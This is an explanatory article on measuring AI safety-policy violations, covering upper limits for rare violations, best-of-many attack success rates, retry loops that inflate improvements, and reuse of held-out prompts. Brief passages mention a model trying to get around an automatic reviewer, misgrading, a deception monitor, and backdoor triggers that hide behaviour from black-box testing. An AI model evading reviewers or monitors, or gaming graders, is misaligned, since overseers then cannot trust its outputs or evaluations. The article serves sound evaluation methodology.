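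Google DeepMind reports both violations in text and unjustified refusals, and its results show that neither measure can substitute for the other. Both fell with Gemini 3 Flash and rose with Gemini 3.7 Flash. With *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, released in July 2026, the measure of unjustified refusals rose by 5.32 points.

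## The case for reporting an upper limit on what remains

To decide whether to offer the assistant to customers, the pharmacy needs to know how often it will still violate the policy. The 4 flags in 40 prompts suggest a residual rate of 10% on prompts like these, but another 40 of the same kind could easily draw 2 flags or 6. On this view, the developer should report the highest residual rate that is plausible given the test results. The pharmacy can then decide whether it could tolerate that rate, knowing that the true rate is unlikely to be higher.

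A developer also can't improve an upper limit by testing less. Suppose the refinement had cut the flags from 10 to zero. The developer could announce a 100% reduction whether the benchmark had 40 prompts or 4,000. The upper limit on the residual rate would be 7.2% with 40 prompts and less than 0.1% with 4,000.

### From zero flags to an upper limit

Suppose that the true violation rate is p and the judge makes no mistakes. Each response then complies with probability 1 − p, and n unrelated responses all comply with probability (1 − p)^n. If the true rate were 10%, the pharmacy would see 40 clean responses only 1.5% of the time. If it were 5%, the pharmacy would see them 13% of the time. A clean test therefore makes 10% hard to believe but not 5%. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean test 5% of the time:

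(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives an upper limit of 7.2% for 40 prompts and 0.57% for 520. These are 95% limits because, over many tests, limits calculated this way would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is roughly 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or complications about the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients.

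AI developers also publish rates of zero without an upper limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model tried to get around an automatic reviewer in 0.0% of samples. The paper also cites a study that found no misgrading by a model in 2,800 runs, a result with an upper limit of about 0.11%.

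### The limit for 4 flags in 40

When a test does produce flags, the developer finds the rate at which that many or fewer would appear only 5% of the time. For the pharmacy, this is the rate at which the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 flags in 40 add up to 5%. Statisticians call it the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, upper limit. Here it is 21.4%, more than twice the observed rate of 10%.

| Result | Observed rate | Upper 95% limit |
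|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 7.2% |
| 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| 4 of 40 | 10% | 21.4% |
| 40 of 400 | 10% | 12.8% |
| 0 of 520 | 0% | 0.57% |
| 0 of 2,100 | 0% | 0.14% |

The usual textbook approximation, based on the normal curve, gives an upper limit of 17.8% for 4 violations in 40 responses. For 0 in 40 it gives a limit of 0%, which would mean that 40 responses without a violation prove the true rate is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, a medical paper about trials with few or no adverse events, recommends the exact calculation in both situations.

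The limits in the table are one-sided, so they allow a 5% chance that the limit falls below the true rate. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end is higher, at 23.7% for 4 of 40 and 8.8% for 0 of 40. A developer should say which kind of limit it is reporting.

### How far a clean test should shift belief

An upper limit separates plausible rates from implausible ones, but readers can't tell from it how much more confident to be after a clean test. Kaur proposed a way to calculate this in a July 2026 preprint. Suppose a later version of the pharmacy's assistant gets no flags on the 40 prompts, and the pharmacist wants to know whether its violation rate is 1%, which is too high, or 0.5%, which is acceptable.

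1. The pharmacist calls the unacceptable rate p_u and the acceptable rate p_s. Here p_s is half of p_u, as in most of Kaur's examples.
2. A system with a 1% rate would pass all 40 prompts with probability 0.99^40, or 66.9%. A system with a 0.5% rate would pass with probability 0.995^40, or 81.8%.
3. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n. Here it is about 0.82.
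4. The pharmacist multiplies the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to 45%.

Forty clean responses barely help distinguish these two rates, because either system would probably have passed. With 520 clean responses, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%.

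The ratio moves back toward 1, where the data give no evidence either way, as the two rates being compared get lower. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean responses give a ratio of 0.77, so someone who started out giving the higher rate a 50% chance would still give it about 43%.

### How often a bad system passes

Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a clean result from a system whose true rate is too high. Its probability is (1 − p)^n again:

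| True violation rate | 40 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 96.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

These are the chances that a system with the stated rate passes. The chance that a system which passed has that rate is different, because it also depends on how common such systems are.

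The same formula shows how many prompts a developer needs to support a particular claim. The next table gives Kaur's sample sizes, which assume a clean test and an acceptable rate half that in the column heading.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with the higher rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
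| The odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The pharmacy's 40 prompts are too few for any of these. Testing on them could halve the odds only if the higher rate were at least about 3.4%. A report can give an upper limit at any sample size, although with few prompts the limit may be too high to be useful.

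The claim a developer needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an assistant with the higher rate would be 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a good one. The pharmacy should then release it only once the odds of the higher rate have fallen to 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, that takes 915 clean responses when the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

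### Common violations and very rare ones

Kaur concludes from this arithmetic that critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless are wrong about common violations. If a system responds to all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark, without a violation, the odds that its violation rate is 1% fall more than tenfold.

No fixed benchmark of feasible size can give useful reassurance about very rare violations. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the feasible maximum. Even a test of that size that finds no violations can't halve the odds of a violation rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. For violations that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

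The maximum of 100,000 is an assumption, and developers may be able to exceed it when a program does the judging. Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand responses to measure one rare coding error directly, and they report that OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts. Using more prompts makes lower rates measurable, but a rate ten times lower always needs about ten times as many prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

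Better analysis of the same responses doesn't remove the problem. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. If each test prompt has probability ε of containing the trigger, the probability that none of the m prompts contains it is (1 − ε)^m. In that case, a safe model would have given the same answers. The paper proves that every method of estimating risk from those answers has a worst-case error of at least a constant times that probability.

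Kaur's second conclusion does leave room for skilled testers. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, as about 4,400 clean prompts would for a 0.1% rate. If the team would also succeed against 85% of safe systems, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. These success rates are invented, and a real team could learn its success rate against unsafe systems only by attacking a system known to be unsafe. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the attackers send, because each message depends on earlier replies.

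Kaur, the preprint's only author, works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. That matters little for the formulas, which Kaur calls elementary and which readers can check with a calculator. The harm rates are weaker, since Kaur had to assume them because developers publish few estimates for frontier models.

The result also depends heavily on which two rates are compared. 520 clean responses cut the odds of a 1% rate about 14-fold relative to a 0.5% rate, but about 110-fold relative to a 0.1% rate. A developer could make a clean test sound far stronger by naming a lower acceptable rate afterwards, so they should fix and publish both rates before the test.

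### When one violation outweighs a clean test

With the pharmacy's 40 prompts, finding a single violation is stronger evidence about whether the rate is 1% or 0.5% than finding none. One violation multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.64, while finding none divides them by 1.22.

With 520 prompts and the same two rates, a clean test now changes the odds more than a single violation does. A clean test divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, and one violation divides them by about 7. A system with a 1% rate would produce about five violations in 520 responses, and one with a 0.5% rate would produce two or three, so a single violation fits the lower rate better.

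When the acceptable violation rate is half the unacceptable one, a clean test and a single violation are equally strong evidence at an unacceptable rate of roughly 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. That is 1.7% for 40 prompts and 0.13% for 520. At lower rates, one violation is stronger evidence than a clean test. As the rates approach zero, a clean test provides almost no evidence, while one violation nearly doubles the odds that the rate is the unacceptable one.

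Reproducing a violation also shows that the system is capable of it. If the assistant recommends a dose of a prescription medicine every time someone phrases the request as a story, the pharmacy knows that this violation can happen. No number of clean responses to other prompts could show that it was impossible.

### What an upper limit leaves out

All of these calculations assume independent prompts, but 40 variations on a few templates provide less information than 40 unrelated questions. They also assume that the judge applies the same standard throughout. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers will find more events, which makes a rare category easier to measure, but the limit then describes borderline answers as well as serious ones. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test.

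Even when these assumptions hold, the limit doesn't show whether the refinement helped, because it depends only on the second count. Reichherzer and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3-8B, a small language model they had trained further to write a safer form of password-style comparison in code. The original and retrained models would typically each produce no failures in 2,000 responses, so both would have an upper limit of 0.15% even if the training had made failures rarer.

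A second objection is that decisions should not be based on a worst plausible rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A dye that radiologists had used for years caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new dye caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the old dye's known risk. A hospital that compared those two figures would reject the new dye even though it had caused no serious reactions.

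They recommend starting from what doctors already know. If the new dye's risk is probably similar to the old one's, and very likely no more than five times as high, then after 167 clean cases the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% limit is 0.11%. These much lower figures depend heavily on the starting assumption. A developer convinced that its refinement worked could choose an equally hopeful assumption, while the rule of three at least gives everyone the same limit from the same data.

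Their other example shows that a cautious limit can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, on a test that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Their own estimate of the rate was lower, which raised her chance to 5.3%.

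A developer who pessimistically used the upper limit as the baseline would make a similar mistake. The upper limit for the pharmacy's first test, 10 of 40, is 38.7%, so the fall to the observed 10% would be a 74% reduction instead of 60%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns against using the rule of three to compare interventions, and points out that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism.

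### Forecasting violations too rare to observe

Several recent methods try to estimate rare rates instead of only setting an upper limit on them, because sampling one response per prompt misses most of the risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Some of that rise could come from the judge's errors, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests the model always answered safely.

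*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt a probability of producing the bad behaviour and tracks how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts rises. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 in 100 have at least a 10^−6 chance of a violation and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, as prompts became ten times rarer. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold step, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have about a 0.2% chance of a violation, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

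When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their tests of the riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The forecasts assume that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, and most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general. The method fits its line to the ten highest probabilities, which would be a quarter of a 40-prompt benchmark and would reveal little about rare extremes.

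Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. They alter the model's internal activity so that it answers harmfully more often, then give less weight to answers that the alteration made more likely. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking rewording can change the probability a great deal. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B had a 0.02% chance of answering the original wording harmfully and a 45% chance with the worst of 25 paraphrases.

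*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains AI agents so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst failures in deployment.

Reichherzer and colleagues' method can estimate the failure rate both before and after further training, which a pair of upper limits can't do. It compares the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to each next word, then reverses the training's effect and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common. In the coding example, 124 of 1,024 responses from the exaggerated model failed. The researchers use the word probabilities in those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the exaggeration shrinks, and from that they estimate the rates for the two real models.

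They report estimates down to about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 judged responses, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs the full word probabilities from both versions, which outsiders can get only for openly released models. Its accuracy may also be too low for the comparison a developer cares about. A 60% reduction is a 2.5-fold fall, so a threefold error in either estimate could hide it completely.

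## Whether the before and after figures measure the same thing

On the strictest view, the pharmacy's developer should not compare 10 of 40 with 4 of 40 until it has shown that both counts measure the same thing. The comparison can mislead if the assistant had more attempts at each question in the second test, or if the developer kept the second version because it happened to do well on these prompts. This is true even when both counts are correct and the fall is too large for chance to explain.

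Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper about attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts for which testers got a system to misbehave, so it is a flagged rate measured by people trying to push it up. Researchers often use these rates to conclude that one system is safer than another or that a safeguard worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that the rates often can't support such conclusions.

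### Observed rates and what they estimate

The pharmacy's 10 of 40 is an observed rate. The claim that the new instructions work is about the probability that the assistant breaks the policy when asked the kind of question the developer cares about. The developer can't observe this probability directly. Statisticians call it the estimand, and they call the observed rate an estimate of it.

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand by what counts as a violation, which population the prompts come from, and under what conditions the system answers. A comparison is sound only if the two estimands are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each observed rate is a good estimate of its own estimand, which they call measurement validity.

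A medical trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new drug illustrates a failure of coherence. More patients will be alive after two years than after three even if the drug does nothing. Enrolling more patients would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

Validity can fail because of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that used 160 "harmful" prompts based on the usage policies of large AI providers and reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category of political activities. They compared the ten prompts in that category with OpenAI's policy and judged that complying with one would clearly violate it, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts asked only whether the model could do a forbidden thing. If a developer's system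 drew fewer flags on such a list after a change, it might only have stopped answering questions that the policy allows. Validity also suffers if the judge makes more mistakes on one version's responses than on the other's.

Two scores from the same test may not be comparable. If the test prompts end up in the new version's training data, the second score no longer measures what the first one did. A valid comparison can also use different tests. For example, a developer comparing a system's behaviour in English and in French needs different prompts for each language, but the same definition of a violation.

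### Counting the best of several attempts

The number of attempts is part of the conditions, and it can change a rate more than anything else in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each prompt and scored the most promising one. For the second, they collected one. If a prompt has probability p of producing a harmful response, the probability of at least one in K attempts is:

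1 − (1 − p)^K

A prompt that succeeds only 1% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in 392 attempts with a probability of 98%.

To see how much of the higher rate came from how successes were counted, they tested 100 prompts on Meta's 2023 Llama 2 chat models. They collected 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, or about 240,000 responses per model. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the responses became more random.

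The two measures diverge because the single-attempt rate is an average that doesn't show how success is spread across prompts. If 20 of the 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% for both a single attempt and the best of 49. If every prompt succeeds a fifth of the time, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but nearly every prompt succeeds at least once in 49 attempts. Settings that made the output more random moved the model part of the way from the first pattern towards the second. The smaller Llama 2 chat model's single-attempt rate rose more noticeably with randomness, so counting the best of 49 attempts did not explain all of that model's increase.

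Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-several rate also show that the method beats simply repeating the prompt. In their test of the 160 prompts, submitting each prompt unaltered 50 times produced at least one success for 83%. The best of 17 specialised methods in the earlier study reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only a rough guide.

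### Redraws with no critique at all

A loop that regenerates flagged responses counts a prompt as compliant if any attempt passes, just as the attackers' rate counts a prompt as a success if any attempt produces a violation. In the loop, extra attempts favour the developer.

Suppose that the loop does nothing clever. When the judge flags a response, the system discards it and asks the model the same question again, up to k times. Let p_i be the chance that the judge flags a response to prompt i. The final response is flagged only if the first response and all k redraws are, which has this probability if the attempts are independent:

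p_i × p_i × … × p_i = p_i^(k+1)

The expected flagged rate on the benchmark is the average of p_i^(k+1) over the prompts. If the pharmacy's benchmark has 20 prompts with a 50% chance of a flag and 20 with no chance, the expected rate is 25% with no redraws, 12.5% with one and 6.25% with two. With two redraws, the developer could therefore report a 75% reduction even though the model, its instructions and its policy are unchanged.

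The size of the fall depends on how the chances are spread:

| Chances of a flag | No redraws | One redraw | Two redraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts at 100%, 30 at 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 prompts at 50%, 20 at 0% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 40 prompts at 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |

Redraws can't help with a prompt whose responses always violate the policy, and they help most when every prompt occasionally produces a violation. A developer can't tell which row applies from one response per prompt, because all three rows start at 10 expected flags in 40.

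Real prompts seem to be a mixture of some whose verdicts vary between draws and others whose verdicts don't. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting for how random the output is). The judge's verdict changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Some of those changes came from changing the temperature, which a redraw would normally leave alone. With the temperature fixed and a different judge, the share of prompts whose verdict changed ranged from 5.1% to 23.6%. Redraws would therefore have done nothing for most of these prompts, and the model already refused most of them. The benefit depends on the prompts that get flagged, and a developer can measure how often each one is flagged by running it 20 times.

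### When the lower rate is real

If the deployed assistant runs the same loop, with the same judge and the same limit on redraws, customers receive the final response and the lower rate is real. With two redraws, the flagged rate on questions like these would be 6.25%. In this example, the loop would require an average of 15 extra responses, and 15 extra checks by the judge, for every 40 questions.

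If the deployed assistant sends its first response, customers get the 25% rate, and the loop's score describes a system they don't use. This could easily happen if, for example, the judge is a large model that the developer can afford to run on 40 test prompts but not on every customer's question.

A comparison between two models has the same problem if only the newer one runs in a loop. The developer should test both with the loop or both without it. Either comparison makes sense, but the two may give different results because redraws help a model with many occasional violations more than one with a few persistent ones.

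Retesting only the failures produces a similar false gain. If 20 of the 40 prompts each fail half the time, and the developer rewrites the instructions and reruns only the ten that were flagged, about five would pass even if the new instructions had no effect. About five of the other prompts would now fail, but the developer would not see this without rerunning all 40. In the test by Parziale and colleagues, all 262 prompts had already received an UNSAFE verdict, so some would probably have passed on a second run without any rewriting.

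### Separating the critique from the extra attempts

Most response loops also give the model a critique of its response. To learn whether the critique helps, the developer needs a control in which the model gets the same number of retries without one.

Suppose the pharmacy's loop, with one rewrite, had cut the flags from 10 to 4. If 20 of the prompts each had a 50% chance of a flag, redrawing the 10 flagged responses once without a critique would be expected to leave 5 flags. The redraw would then account for 50 of the 60 percentage points of the loop's reduction, and the critique for at most the other 10, which is one response.

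*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) uses a related control, in which the second model revises the first response without a critic's feedback. It defines the critique's gain as the difference between the scores with and without the critic, which separates the effect of the critique from the effect of a second pass. A careful developer would also run a redraw control, in which the model starts again without seeing its first response.

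So far, mathematics problems offer better evidence than policy tests, because a program can check the answers. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models write eight solutions to each problem, criticise and correct each solution four times, and take a vote. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 58.0% of 500 problems this way, compared with 29.4% when it voted over eight solutions without refining them. They present this as evidence that refining solutions is better than sampling more of them.

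The comparison uses equal numbers of solutions, but each refined solution takes 13 calls to the model, so the total is 104 calls against 8. Bilal and colleagues report the extra computation. They also ran the procedure without the critique step, so the model got no feedback on its errors. It still solved 55.6% of the problems, so 26.2 points of the 28.6-point gain remained. Their larger mathematics model gained only 2.6 points on the same problems, and 1.4 of those remained without the critique.

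Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, instead counted every token (word or piece of a word) that a method made the model write, including critiques, and compared the method with a plain vote over as many solutions as the model could write with the same number of tokens. The 36 comparisons covered models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and two sets of 150 problems. No method did significantly better than the vote in any comparison. Methods did significantly worse in ten, though only two of those results remained significant after a correction across all 36. At the largest model size, Self-Refine, the loop by Madaan and colleagues, scored 3.6 points below the vote on one set and 6.3 points below on the other.

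These results don't transfer directly to policies. A pharmacy can't take a vote over eight differently worded replies, and Mirzaei's models were small. Mirzaei's methods also had no access to the correct answer, whereas in a policy loop the judge that stops the loop often makes the final count too. This makes redraws a harder control to beat, because the system can stop as soon as its score is good. Huang and colleagues, whom Mirzaei cites, found that many reported gains from self-correction came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop.

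Mirzaei also found that Reflexion, a method in which the model retries only if it thinks its answer was wrong, never retried with the smallest model, because that model judged all its answers correct. The method therefore behaved like a single attempt, but its scores didn't show this. A developer who reports results from a retry loop should say how many responses the loop rewrote.

The best evidence that critique helps comes from a trained critic. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trained one alongside an AI agent that carries out tasks such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. After a first attempt, the agent made either eight attempts guided by the critic or eight fresh attempts without it. Early in training, the guided attempts raised the average reward in the shop by 6.54 and the fresh ones by 0.81. Late in training, the gains were 7.54 and 0.23. In a simulated science laboratory,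 the gains from guided attempts were smaller, between 2.82 and 3.78, but still several times the gains from fresh attempts.

This control is an imperfect guide to response loops because it averages the eight fresh attempts. That average should be about as good as the first attempt, so a gain near zero was almost certain. A loop that stops at the first passing attempt would have gained more. The study does show that the critic's advice made a typical attempt better, which redraws can't do. A trained critic that improves typical attempts could also fix responses to prompts where every redraw would violate the policy.

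### What the critique gives away

A critique can also help by telling the model what it will be graded on. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. The models had up to five attempts, and they got no feedback in one condition and were told which criteria they had failed in another.

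Without feedback, each model's pass rate changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points from the first attempt to the fifth. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, and most of the larger models also improved greatly.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues showed two models the whole checklist without telling them which criteria they had missed:

| Information before each new attempt | Llama 3.1 70B, fifth attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fifth attempt |
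|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The criteria that the last attempt failed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

The first attempts had scored 4.7% and 29.5%. Both models could evidently fix many of their errors but could not find them without help. Newer models may be better at finding them.

The feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score, so the figures at the top and bottom of the table measure different abilities. The 31.3% measures how well Gemini 2.5 Pro answers when it has to find its own mistakes, and the 94.7% measures how well it follows corrections from the checklist. Comparing them is useful if the checklist will be available in real use, but misleading otherwise.

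A policy loop has an advantage over an examination because the policy is also available in deployment. The pharmacy can legitimately give its assistant the dosing rule with every question. Parziale and colleagues likewise gave the refiner the judge's findings on which guidelines a response had broken.

Lee and colleagues also tested partial feedback, telling the models about only half the criteria. The models fixed most of the problems they were told about but struggled with the rest. So if the pharmacy's judge checks only for dose recommendations, a good score after rewriting is weak evidence that the assistant has stopped breaking the other rules, such as one against diagnosing illnesses.

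### More outputs reach the policy check

The before and after figures can also count different sets of responses. In Jouini's infrastructure-code study, policy failures rose from 9 to 14 when GPT-4o could retry its failed files, although more files passed overall.

The overall pass rates use all 186 tasks. The policy failures, however, can come only from files that had already passed two earlier checks, one for valid settings and one for parts that fit together. Before the retries, 46 files failed one of those checks and 140 reached the policy check. Afterwards, 15 failed and 171 reached it. The same subtraction for two of Jouini's other comparisons gives quite different results:

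| Comparison | Policy failures | Files that reached the policy check | Share of those files that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without and with retries | 9 → 14 | 140 → 171 | 6.4% → 8.2% |
| GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.4, one attempt each | 18 → 28 | 95 → 144 | 18.9% → 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B alone, and with documentation search and retries | 9 → 17 | 35 → 134 | 25.7% → 12.7% |

The number of policy failures rose by at least half in every row. But among the files that reached the check, GPT-5.4's broke the policy about as often as GPT-4o's, and Qwen's broke it half as often with the extra help as without it. It would have been wrong to report a rise in the violation rate in either case.

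Jouini calls the rise from 9 to 14 "failure promotion" and says it is not a regression. The numbers only partly support this. If files had kept failing the policy check at the original 6.4%, 171 files would have produced 11 failures, not 14. The three extra failures could be due to chance, or the files rescued by retries may have been harder than those that passed the early checks straight away. Jouini ran each configuration once, so the data can't separate these explanations.

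The right denominator depends on the claim. A company that deploys only files that pass the first two checks needs the share of those files that break the policy. A developer who wants to know how often a request ends in a policy failure should divide by all 186 tasks, which gives 4.8% before and 7.5% after.

Jouini also checked whether the 14 failures were what they appeared to be. When GPT-4o could read the text of the policy, 11 of the 14 files passed. The policies for those 11 required particular names for parts of the file, such as "example" for a storage unit, which the task descriptions hadn't mentioned. The other three failures came from faults in the benchmark, two of them from rules that contradicted themselves. So none of the 14 is good evidence that the model would break a policy it had been told about. A developer whose benchmark contained such tasks could cut its violations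 sharply by adding the names to the instructions, without making the model's behaviour any safer.

### Keeping the best of ten versions

In system refinement, the developer rather than the loop makes several attempts. Suppose that the pharmacy's developer writes ten new sets of instructions, tests each on the same 40 prompts, and keeps the one with the fewest flags. Suppose also that none of the ten is any better than the original, so that every version has a true flagged rate of 25%. The expected count for the winner is easy to calculate exactly:

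1. The number of flags for one version, X, follows a binomial distribution with 40 trials and a probability of 0.25. Its average is 10.
2. The probability that one version gets at least x flags is P(X ≥ x). The probability that all ten do is P(X ≥ x)^10.
3. The expected lowest count is the sum of P(X ≥ x)^10 over every x from 1 to 40, which is 5.96.

The developer would therefore expect to report about 6 flags instead of 10, a 40% reduction, after making no improvement at all. The pharmacy's 4 flags would also be much less surprising:

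| Versions tried | Expected flags for the best version | Apparent reduction | Chance that the best version gets 4 flags or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | none | 1.6% |
| 5 | 6.9 | 31% | 8% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 40% | 15% |
| 20 | 5.2 | 48% | 28% |

These figures assume that every prompt has the same 25% chance of a flag and that results are independent between prompts and between versions. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. If 20 prompts have a 50% chance and 20 have none, the best of ten versions is expected to get 6.6 flags instead of 6.0. If the same ten prompts always fail whatever the instructions, and the rest never do, all ten versions get 10 flags and none looks better by chance. Versions that differ by only a few words probably fail on many of the same prompts, so 40% is closer to the top of the range than the middle.

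Choosing the version with the fewest flags is still sensible because, if some versions really are better, the chosen one is more likely to be among them. But its score on those 40 prompts is biased, since the developer selected it for that score.

A developer that reports a drop from 10 of 40 to 4 of 40 needs to state how many new versions it tried, because readers can't tell from those figures whether it tried one or twenty.

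### Held-out prompts and how often to reuse them

The standard fix, as in *PolicyGuard*, is to set some prompts aside before the work begins and test only the chosen version on them. If the ten versions in the example were all equally good, we would expect the chosen version to get 10 flags on 40 held-out prompts of the same kind, and the false gain would disappear.

A developer who sees 9 flags on the held-out prompts will want to edit the instructions and try again, and after a few rounds those prompts have become part of the development set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes this problem in data-analysis contests hosted by the company Kaggle. Kaggle scored entries on a fixed test set throughout a contest, then scored the best ones on a second, unused set. The comparison often showed that contestants had fitted their entries to the first set, although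 they had seen only their scores and never the test data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why repeated use of a benchmark is harder to correct for than the best-of-ten calculation suggests. That calculation works because the developer wrote all ten versions before seeing any results. In practice, developers write each version after seeing how the previous one scored, so there is no fixed list of versions to correct for.

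One of their arguments limits the damage by counting how much the developer could have learned. Suppose that, for any version fixed in advance, the held-out test would mislead with probability at most β. If the developer has received k yes-or-no answers from the test, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, and each could have led to a different version. The probability that the next result misleads is then at most:

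2^k × β

With a β of 1%, the limit is 4% after two yes-or-no answers. If the developer sees exact counts instead, each count can be anything from 0 to 40, so two counts allow 41 × 41 = 1,681 sequences and the formula no longer guarantees anything. An ordinary developer would do less harm than these worst-case limits allow, but they are still a reason for a colleague who guards the held-out prompts to answer "below 5 flags" or "not below 5 flags" instead of giving the number.

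Their method for reusing a held-out set, called Thresholdout, follows the same idea:

1. The developer tests a version on the development prompts and submits it.
2. The program compares its flagged rate on those prompts with its rate on the held-out prompts.
3. If the two rates are close, the developer learns only that they are close.
4. If they differ, the program reports a figure with random noise added, so that the developer can't work out how any single held-out prompt turned out.

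A developer who rarely overfits learns almost nothing about the held-out prompts and can keep using them. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of permitted checks can grow exponentially with n, the number of held-out examples, as long as the number of checks that reveal overfitting grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the limit on checks that reveal overfitting as the method's main limitation and proposes giving only yes-or-no answers.

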